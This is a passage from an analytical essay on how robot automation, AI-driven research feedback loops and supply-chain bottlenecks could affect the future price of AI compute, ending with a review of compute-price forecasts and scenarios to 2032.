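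Chip making could pay for much more robot development than lunch deliveries can. The main question is whether robots would increase chip output or only save wages. Lee points out that fabs have already automated most routine work, so replacing the remaining people might not speed up production much. Cotra replies that the benefit would come from building more fabs. She seems right that the money is in expanding production, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. But that benefit depends on automating construction and machine building, where robotics has advanced less.

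Know-how could be another obstacle. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects future systems to work out the rest by trial and error. AI could learn alongside the present staff for years, so the transition doesn't have to resemble Lee's example.

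Lee and Cotra agree that the cost and number of humanoid robots will be informative. Lee would also watch how easy they are to repair. He expects companies to keep using specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and people for the rest, so a rapid rise in humanoid production would change his mind. Cotra would also count the people the chip and power industries still need. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

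Compute could get much cheaper long before the supply chain needs no human labour. If robots did 95% of the work across the whole chain at negligible cost, they would remove 95% of its labour cost, and the last 5% would have little effect on the price.

### Scarce machines, ore, power and permits

A few remaining human tasks could still limit output. In economists Jones and Tonetti's growth model, every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Binder replies that people freed from automated work could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Moving workers works best for jobs that AI can teach quickly. Location can also be a problem. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs a human for 1% of its work, and the spare workers may live elsewhere.

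Specialised machines make it harder to expand production of chips than of most products. Binder's tables treat each industry as able to expand by making more of everything it already makes. For EUV machines, this would mean copying ASML, Zeiss and hundreds of their suppliers. A robot that can assemble cars can't necessarily polish Zeiss's mirrors. AI-trained specialists could help both companies open more plants, but the first few doublings of chip production would probably take longer than doublings of ordinary factory output.

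Ore is less likely to stop growth. Mining is about 1% of output in Binder's figures, so if it became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by about 9%. Some metals could still become a problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Electronics makers use around 270 tonnes of gold a year, and people have mined more than 200,000 tonnes, enough for over 700 years at that rate. If electronics production grew a thousandfold, the same stock would last less than a year. Manufacturers would have to use less gold per device, as they did when they replaced much of the gold wiring in chip packages with copper.

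Energy would limit growth sooner. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double at first, because power stations need so much capital, and two more years to double again. If the economy avoided fossil fuels, its overall doubling time would be closer to two years than one. The ultimate limit on energy is much further off, since capturing 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply hundreds of times as much energy as people use today.

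Governments could also refuse to allow such rapid building. Shulman points to China and Dubai as places that have built whole cities quickly, and expects governments to grant more permits when profits are higher. Binder argues that a ban in one country would only move the robots to another, because some government would accept them. This argument is less convincing for chips, because a country that welcomes robot-built fabs still needs EUV machines from the Netherlands, and the Dutch government already restricts their export. A small group of governments could therefore slow the production of chips far more easily than that of steel or solar panels.

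*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and found that most were unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. That seems fair for the economy as a whole, but there is more reason to doubt such fast growth in chip production, because it depends on so few suppliers.

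### Whether more chips would mean cheaper chips

A huge increase in chip production might not lower the price of compute. AI that can do any human job resembles skilled labour, and economies have always found more work for skilled people, so the chips that run it might stay expensive. But AI is also a manufactured product, and such products usually get cheaper with more production and competition.

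Whether the rent on computing power rises or falls depends on whether demand or supply grows faster. Better AI and more robots increase the demand for chips, and the resulting profits pay for more fabs. Both demand and supply can keep growing until the economy runs short of energy or materials. With a price elasticity of one, if demand at the old rent triples every year while supply doubles, the rent rises 50% a year. If instead supply triples and demand doubles, the rent falls by a third each year.

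Demand would probably grow faster than supply at first. Companies can install new AI software on existing chips within weeks, but a fab takes years to build. If an H100 could replace a worker who earns $100 an hour, users might bid its rent up from under $3 an hour to almost $100 while chips were scarce. Binder expects something similar for physical goods in general, with investors outbidding other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Prices would rise before they fell, and total production would take several years to double.

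A robot boom would also make capital expensive. If robots and factories can double every year, investors can earn up to 100% a year by building more of them, and they will expect as much from AI chips. For the GPU server in the earlier example, raising the interest rate from 9.3% to 100% would increase the yearly cost from 25.9% of the purchase price to 116.6%, or 4.5 times as much. The server's price would have to fall 78% to keep the yearly cost from rising.

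High returns would also raise a chip's purchase price, because every supplier would need to earn them. In the invented supply chain used earlier to explain embodied labour, a chip costs $1,173 when suppliers earn 10% on their inputs and $3,340 when they earn 100%. Together, the two effects would raise the chip's rent almost 13-fold at today's wages. Labour costs throughout the chain would have to fall 92% to return the rent to its old level.

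Robots might just about achieve that. Suppose a $30,000 robot lasts three years and does as much per hour as a person. With interest at 100%, it costs about $40,000 a year, or $4.60 an hour if it runs nonstop. That is 91% less than the $50 wage in the example. The rent for a chip would therefore be slightly higher than before the robots arrived, even without counting repairs, electricity or scarcity profits.

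If investors' returns fell back to 10%, the same robot would cost about $1.50 an hour and the chip's rent would fall by roughly 97%, apart from payments for minerals, energy and market power. So even if robots automate the whole chain, most of the fall in the price of compute may come only when the boom slows.

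## Whether AI research can shorten the physical route

AI systems that do research don't need robots, so they could start to make compute cheaper before robots have built any fabs. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Earlier technologies had feedback loops too; for example, better chips run better chip-design software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the research.

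### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the work of making more chips, including mining the materials and building the fabs.

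| Loop | Time lag | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring it into fabs, and many months to make enough chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 5 |

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the odds at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. Their analysis, which they call a rough research note, assumes that AI has already automated all the work in a loop and ignores regulation and other human obstacles. The economists Trammell and Korinek also expect more from automating production than from automating research. In their review of growth theory, automating production alone would greatly raise economic growth, while automating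 research alone might not.

Better software and better chip technology make results cheaper, while the production loop mainly adds chips. Using energy captured on Earth, the loop could increase production by up to five orders of magnitude, but each chip might still cost as much as one does today.

Forethought's estimate that software could improve by twelve orders of magnitude is the sum of two guesses. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 operations to train, while a human brain learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore reduce the operations needed by five orders of magnitude. The other seven are for how far software could surpass the brain, which Forethought calls very uncertain.

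The lags also vary within each loop. A fab can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, but ASML has to build and install an improved machine before anyone can use it. Forethought expects the faster loops to produce AI that shortens the slower ones. It thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day or so eventually, about 100 times as fast as now, and notes that fruit flies can double their number, and so their number of brains, within days. This is weak evidence about how fast anyone can build a fab, though it does show that nature can copy small computers quickly.

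### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Whether a loop speeds up depends on its returns to research, r, which is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles. Two hundred people do twice as much research in a year as a hundred people.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each year is proportional to its performance. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, the AI has also become twice as productive, so the next doubling takes just as long. If r is 2, the AI has become four times as productive and needs half the time. If r is 0.5, it is only 1.4 times as productive and needs 1.4 times as long. Measured in doublings of performance instead of research, the rule is:

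**time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)**

If the first doubling of performance takes a year, the formula gives:

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | about 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.6 years | 2.5 years |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that r for software is about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The top and bottom rows of the table show the ends of that range, so the estimate is compatible with almost any outcome.

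Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of research effort. If software becomes 12% more efficient in a year when research effort grows 10%, r is 1.2. Epoch AI's estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for training image-recognition models and 3.5 for software that solves logical problems. The estimate of 1.2 also includes an upward adjustment, because better software lets AI do new things as well as do old things with less compute, and a downward one, because compute for experiments is limited. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise found that software probably improves faster than research effort grows.

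### The estimate for chips

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from a much higher r and adjust it four times:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Historical gain in operations per dollar | about 5 |
| Count only human thinking, which they take to be 60% of research inputs | about 3 |
| Add the gain from more capable AI | about 6 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find | about 4 |
| Allow for limits of the present technology | lower, but "comfortably above 1" |

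The starting value of 5 agrees with the record for transistor density, which doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. But the cost of a transistor has fallen only about 6% a year since 2015, based on the wafer prices and Nvidia chips compared earlier. If research effort kept growing at its historical rate of about 7% a year, r for transistor cost was around 0.9 before any of the adjustments. AI chips improved much faster than transistor cost did, but largely through design gains that are running out.

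The exact labour share makes little difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending, rather than 60%, which would raise the result from 3 to 3.5. Labour's share of chip research spending may be well below either figure because the work needs expensive machines and test wafers, but it would have to fall to 20% before r dropped to 1. Multiplying r by the labour share at all is a bigger worry than which share to use. With a share of 60%, this method implies that a thousand times as much thinking, with the same laboratories, produces about 63 times as much research. That is hard to believe when engineers can only test a chipmaking process by running wafers through it.

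Davidson and colleagues next double r, because a better chip lets developers both run more AI researchers and train smarter ones. They use the lower end of an earlier estimate, so this is not a reckless assumption. However, the adjustment concerns how quickly AI speeds up its own progress. Someone renting a chip gets only the cheaper operations, so the relevant figure for the price of compute is still 3.

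The last two adjustments are judgements rather than calculations. Cutting 6 to 4 removes a third, which would also turn 3 into 2. If the estimate starts from the recent cost of transistors instead, the 60% share alone would leave r at about 0.5. So r is well above 1 only if chip designers keep finding gains that don't come from cheaper transistors.

Davidson and colleagues add up the r values of loops that run together. If software and chips each had an r of 0.7, neither loop could speed up by itself, but together they could. The values also tend to be high or low together. If extra intelligence helps little with research, for example, every loop is weaker.

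*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such combinations mathematically. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads within six years to a "singularity", meaning growth to infinity in a finite time.

Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that computing speed can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed to go round the loop shrinks towards zero. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do all the research on faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if a new generation of chips always takes at least a year, the first ten doublings take 11 years. Progress could still speed up if each generation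 brought a larger gain than the last, but speed would never become infinite.

### More researchers with the same number of chips

The main objection to rapid progress in software is that AI researchers need compute for experiments. A million automated researchers may have plenty of ideas and no chips to test them on. Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

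**research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which is the assumption behind the 60% adjustment for chips.

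Suppose the two have equal weight and both start at 1. If the number of researchers rises tenfold while compute stays the same, and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. For other values of σ, the results are:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 16 | about 325 |
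| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when wages rose and computing became cheaper. σ is above 1 if companies use over 1% more compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The paper's first estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute easily.

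Their second estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the first is based on the number of operations and the second on the number of experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that a single experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper.

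Neither estimate is solid. They rest on 27 observations, one per company per year, and much of the wage data comes from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments, which it is supposed to study, never changed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much research and development compute for experiments as for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

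The first estimate also drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.893 with another way of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar. But in their model, an explosion is possible with σ below 1 only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible. A σ of 0.893 would hardly matter for a long time, since the limit in the table is about 325 times today's effort, while a σ near zero would matter at once.

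One reply to the objection is that AI could choose its experiments more carefully and learn from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, researchers can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't remove the limit, because AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. There is also evidence that many improvements in algorithms show their value only at large scale, so small tests could miss them.

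Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Their reply applies to tasks people do now, but experiments still need chips even when AI designs them. Eth and Davidson accept that the objection has some merit, and after allowing for it they consider an r of 0.5 to 2 reasonable for software.

### Evidence from 2026

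AI companies now use their own models for much of their work on AI, so researchers can look for a speed-up directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the software loop must be to sustain itself without more staff or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

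They assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is 1. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency then has to cause at least a 2.7-fold increase in research effort. That gain adds about 6.5 points to the index, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual figure has probably been lower than 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, a compounded gain of 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. If it is, the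 average over the whole period understates the loop's current strength.

They collect other figures that the companies have published:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by its models, Claude Mythos Preview beat the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
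- At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to AI coding within the company grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

All three suggest that researchers rely on AI much more than they used to, but none measures how much faster research advances. Engineers can merge more code without learning more from it. OpenAI's figure describes an expense, and we can't tell how large that expense has become without the starting share. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but an earlier METR experiment with experienced programmers had found that AI slowed them down. That experiment used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys.

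*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets a more hopeful result from a different model. Most earlier models imply that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli avoids this by separating efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on a given number of chips, from capability, which determines what share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough, or research is held up by having too few AI researchers or by waiting for people to do the tasks AI can't.

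Tadepalli puts the return at 1.07 for efficiency (with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52) and at 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more useful result.

The 1.07 is the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5 times) divided by the logarithm of annual staff growth at leading AI companies (about 2.4 times). If research effort instead grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, about 3.3 times a year, the return would be 0.77. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. It is therefore better evidence about which improvements matter than about whether progress will speed up.

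Even a loop that soon stops producing gains could make AI cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results easily, such as in making models run faster. This progress may come in spurts. If chips already run at half their maximum speed on some calculation, the best possible program can only double that speed. And if a job consists of two equally expensive parts and AI improves only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Halving the cost would still be worthwhile, and users would get the savings without waiting for new chips.

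In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%.

### What research could speed up in the physical world

In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks delay the others. In chip making, many of the remaining tasks are physical and must be done in sequence.

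Robot control is the easiest part to improve through research, because it is software. A company can send a better control program to every robot it has already sold. Developers could also practise many tasks in simulation, though they would still have to test the results on real machines. Better software also cannot repair worn motors.

Higher yield, simpler processes and more uptime could increase production without new fabs. If engineers raised the yield of a large AI chip from 60% to 90%, the same wafers would provide 50% more working chips. Cutting a process from 1,000 steps to 900 would let the same machines process about 11% more wafers, if the steps take equally long. Raising uptime from 75% to 90% would increase wafer output by 20%. Together, these improvements would double a fab's output of working chips.

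AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months, so doubling the output of existing fabs would provide only about seven months of growth at that pace, and engineers could do it only once. Even that would be an extraordinary success, and memory makers would need a similar one before the extra dies could become finished chips.

Research on factory design could help for longer. If AI produced a standard fab that builders could assemble from finished modules, each new one might take less time than the last. AI could also coordinate thousands of deliveries and find mistakes before construction begins. So far these are only plausible ideas. Organisation and experience clearly matter, but even Taiwan's practised builders need about two years to build a fab.

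If AI did all the thinking instantly and everything physical took as long as it does now, these waits would remain:

| Improvement | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Better training method | Train a new model | About 3 months |
| New chip on an existing process | Make, test and package the first chips | 5 to 6 months |
| More wafers from a known process | Build and equip a fab in Taiwan | About 2 years |
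| New type of EUV machine | Build it (1 year), install it (6 months), run four rounds of test wafers (1 year) | About 2.5 years |

The four rounds in the last row are an assumption, and a completely new process could need many more. The second row applies only if the first version of the chip works, which is rare. New designs can still spread quickly once they are in production. When capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old, so most computing would soon run on the better chips if that growth continued.

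Companies could shorten some of these waits by spending more. A fab can process test wafers first at each machine, though this delays wafers it could sell. TSMC could order machines before it knows exactly how it will use them. ASML and Zeiss could build spare capacity. Some of this spending is worthwhile only if managers are confident about future demand, and better forecasts from AI might make them more confident.

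Other delays are part of the process itself, such as the slow polishing of mirrors for EUV machines. Research might find a faster way to polish them, but someone would have to make mirrors that way, measure them and run them in a machine before ASML could rely on the method. The first improvement would still be developed at today's speed, and only later ones could benefit from it.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves until the same work takes about a thousandth as many operations, and then progress slows until chip technology and production catch up. Existing chips could then do more work, but the price of each operation would still depend on new machines, wafers and fabs.

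## Forecasts of compute prices

Most forecasts of compute prices extend a past trend and assume a point at which it slows down. They leave out mines, fabs and research loops. Two forecasts from the early 2020s are old enough to compare with what has happened since.

### Cotra's forecast from 2020

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy, which required a price of compute for every year up to 2100. She assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after rising by six orders of magnitude. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that this is half the progress of the previous 60 years, and that Cotra called the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model.

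The doubling time was in line with past data. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* lists a 2019 estimate of 2.32 years for ordinary processors, and its own figure for GPUs was 2.46. Cotra also listed where the gains of the next 20 years might come from:

| Source of the gain | Increase in operations per dollar |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3× |
| Chips designed for AI, with shorter numbers and faster connections | 6× |
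| Chip makers spread research costs over more years | 2× |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2× |
| Economies of scale and specialisation | 2× |
| All together | 144× |

Doubling every 2.5 years for 20 years would give 256×, so the list supports a slightly slower rate, about 2.8 years per doubling.

So far, purchase prices have fallen faster than she assumed. Her rate implies a 2.1-fold gain between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's sales data show 2.5-fold. Rents were also ahead of her forecast until the shortage. For 2025, Cotra's model assumed about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, on the assumption that developers get a third of a chip's peak speed. On the same assumption, an H100 at $1.70 an hour supplied 7 × 10^17 in October 2025, when her trend gave 5 × 10^17. By late November 2026, the H100 cost $2.95 and supplied only 4 × 10^17,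 while her trend had reached almost 7 × 10^17. (Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would raise both observed figures by about a quarter.)

Cotra got the total roughly right, but most of the gain so far came from chip design, and the last three items on Cotra's list have barely begun. Nvidia earns an 82% gross margin on a B200, and owners still expect better chips to replace theirs within a few years. Cotra expected chips to get better first and cheaper later, so it is too early to judge this part of the forecast.

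Her forecast for algorithms was much less accurate. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, a gain of about fivefold in six years. The later estimate of 2.8× a year gives a gain of almost 500-fold over the same period.

### A model of the physical limits

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu model when transistors will be too small to shrink further. They fitted the model to the speeds of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all progress.

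The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a randomly drawn size, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still divide the same number of transistors among more cores, until each core has too few to work well. In the data, the fewest transistors per core was 600,000 overall and about 2.4 million among GPUs used for AI. In 1,000 simulations, the median date was 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on transistors per core. Progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

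The page converts this into 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, which appears to be a mistake. One such chip does that many operations in three years, so the figure still has to be divided by the chip's price. At $30,000 per chip, the limit would be between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 operations per dollar.

The H100 already does 10^15 operations per second, at the top of the predicted range. The model covers only 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the matrix circuits, so the H100's speed doesn't refute it but does make it a poor guide to AI prices.

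The model also measures transistor size by the name of the process node, which no longer closely matches the physical dimensions on the chip. If every length shrank from 3 to 2 nanometres, 2.25 times as many transistors would fit in the same area, but TSMC estimates that moving from its 3-nanometre node to its 2-nanometre node increases density by only about 15%. Transistor progress may therefore fade earlier than the model predicts. But the model also ignores stacked chips, which could keep performance rising afterwards.

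### The next one to three years

Futures contracts on computing time let buyers and sellers fix a price today for a later month. In *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), CME Group scheduled futures on H100 and B200 rents for 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, the two sides settle in cash against an index from Silicon Data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Silicon Data had already begun selling its own forward curve of expected rents in April.

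Suppose a company needs 1,000 B200s next June and buys 1,000 June futures contracts at $8 an hour. If the index is at $10 in June, the company pays more for its chips but gains $1.46 million on the contracts. Chip owners can sell the same contracts to protect themselves against a fall in prices.

The futures price of GPU time should contain more information about the future than the futures price of gold. Traders can buy gold today and store it, which keeps its futures price close to today's price plus interest. Nobody can store an hour of GPU time, so its futures price depends on the supply and demand traders expect in the delivery month. That price also includes a risk premium, so it isn't a pure forecast.

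The payout on a compute futures contract could depend heavily on which index it uses. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that CME's contracts follow on-demand rents at smaller cloud companies, while large AI developers mostly rent on long contracts. Trading Technologies, which sells trading software, reports that the rival exchange ICE plans a contract based on Ornn's index. That index showed a much larger rise in B200 rents in 2026 than Silicon Data's did, so futures on the same chip could pay out very different amounts on the two exchanges.

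A forward price for one chip is also not a forecast of the price per operation. At the implied rents of late November, 10^18 16-bit operations at peak speed cost $0.82 on an H100 and about $1.06 on a B200. If the B200's rent fell by a third while the H100's stayed the same, the lowest price per operation would fall by only 14%.

Long leases contain forecasts too. If a one-year lease costs $5 an hour and a three-year lease costs $4, the market expects the last two years to average about $3.50, ignoring interest:

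**later rent = (3 × three-year rate − one-year rate) ÷ 2**

The memory shortage should ease around 2028 as new factories open, and competition could then halve the rent of an H200. Hardware progress at 49% a year takes 1.7 years to produce the same gain, so for a forecast up to 2029, the end of the shortage matters about as much as the next generation of chips. Robots will hardly affect prices over this period, because companies are already designing the chips that will be sold in it and building the factories that will make them.

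### After spending stops growing

For the 2030s, the simplest forecast extends the trend in price-performance. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, accepts that trend but argues that the amount of compute behind the largest AI models will grow much more slowly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026, which makes it about 160 times as powerful. That is growth of 3.55× a year, and most of it comes from spending:

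**growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance**

**3.55 ≈ 2.5 × 1.4**

Nesov estimates that the Abilene site will cost $22–28 billion. If costs keep growing 2.35× a year, the rate he calculates, the largest system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more useful by then. If spending stops growing, compute will grow only as fast as price-performance, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

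His 1.4× figure is good evidence for the hardware trend because it includes networking, buildings and power. He estimates that a large H100 system costs about $45,000 per chip in total, and that a Blackwell system costs $55,000 per chip, with each chip 2.5 times as fast. The cost per unit of computing speed therefore halved in about two years.

But the trend itself may depend on spending. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* objects that chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stop growing, research will too, and efficiency gains could fall to almost nothing. The returns to research, r, give an idea of how fast this would happen. If research grows 7% a year and r is 5, chips improve by a factor of e^(5 × 0.07), or 1.42, each year. If research then stays constant, ten more years add 70% to all the research done so far:

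**gain over ten years = 1.7^5 ≈ 14**

Gains would start at 30% a year and fade slowly, to 19% a year in the following decade. With an r of 2, which may be more accurate now that some of the easy design improvements have been made, they would start at 11% a year.

Compute could also become cheaper for a time if spending stopped growing, because demand would no longer exceed supply and chip makers would have to compete for buyers. Another participant in the discussion expects falling Nvidia margins to make data centres 30–60% cheaper, giving unusually large gains before 2030. Nesov answers that this can happen only once. A 60% cost reduction would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

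His forecast assumes that new training methods disappoint and that no other breakthrough arrives before 2045. He doesn't particularly expect this, but can't rule it out. He later allowed for some growth in spending, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

### GATE and an automated economy

*GATE* tries to calculate the price of compute from investment instead of extending a trend. In the model, the price of effective compute is:

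**price = 1 ÷ (H × S)**

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S is how much work each operation does compared with one in 2025. Both grow through research. The equation for hardware is:

**growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × (share of the distance to the limit that remains)**

The constant θ sets the starting rate, φ measures how quickly gains get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. The last term is measured in orders of magnitude, so when H is halfway to its limit on a logarithmic scale, growth is half of what it would otherwise be. S follows the same equation with its own values:

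| | Hardware (H) | Software (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, compounded continuously | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| φ | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Highest possible gain | 100,000× | 10,000× |

With a λ of 0.14, ten times as much research spending makes technology improve only 38% faster. Each tenfold gain in software also cuts its rate of improvement by about half. To offset this slowdown, research spending on software would have to rise about fivefold every year.

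If research spending rose enough to offset the growing difficulty, these values imply that after six years hardware would be 4.7 times as efficient and software 29 times, making effective compute about 140 times cheaper. With constant spending, the gains would be 4.3-fold for hardware and 11-fold for software, making effective compute about 46 times cheaper.

The limits are guesses. *GATE* gives the software limit as 10,000 in its table of parameters and 100,000 in its text. The hardware limit is based on the lowest possible energy use and electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, which implicitly assumes that the chips cost almost nothing.

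Shortages enter through a separate equation, which makes chips more expensive when the stock grows quickly. With the default values, buyers pay this multiple of the ordinary price:

**((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x**

Here x is the capacity added each year as a share of the existing stock. *GATE* assumes that 30% of chips wear out each year, so just replacing them costs 2.3 times the ordinary price. The multiple rises to 10 when x is 1. AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which corresponds to an x of about 1.5 and a multiple of 21. But *GATE* takes the H100's market price as the ordinary price, and buyers have not paid 21 times that price. The default setting therefore exaggerates the cost of fast growth, at least for the AI boom so far.

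In *GATE*, AI takes over a growing share of all work, so the economy grows richer and can spend more on chips and research. The model has no separate equation for robots that make fabs cheaper. It also assumes a planner who acts for everyone's benefit, so no company earns a margin like Nvidia's, and 1 ÷ (H × S) is closer to a cost than to a market price. *GATE* is more useful for studying how much compute an automated economy would build than for predicting rents.

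The forecasts for the three periods rest on quite different assumptions:

| Forecast | Shortages | Chip research | Algorithms | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental futures | Whatever traders expect | Better chips lower the rent of old ones | Can raise or lower demand for chips | Too late to matter |
| Nesov, after 2028 | Not modelled | Price-performance keeps growing 1.4× a year | No breakthrough | None |
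| *GATE* | Fast growth costs more | Depends on spending and slows near a limit | Depend on spending and slow near a limit | Not separate from other automation |

### Scenarios for the end of 2032

None of these forecasts gives the price of a fixed AI result in 2032, but a simple formula can combine their parts. Over the six years from the end of 2026:

**fall in the price of a result = (1 + h)^6 × a^6 × c ÷ m**

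Here h is the yearly growth in hardware price-performance and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. The term c is any extra saving in production, and m is the change in the mark-up, the ratio between the rent and the owner's costs. If recent hardware progress continues, 1.49^6 is 10.9, so each operation gets about 11 times cheaper. Algorithmic gains of 3× a year compound to 729 and gains of 6× to 46,656. The other cases change one thing at a time:

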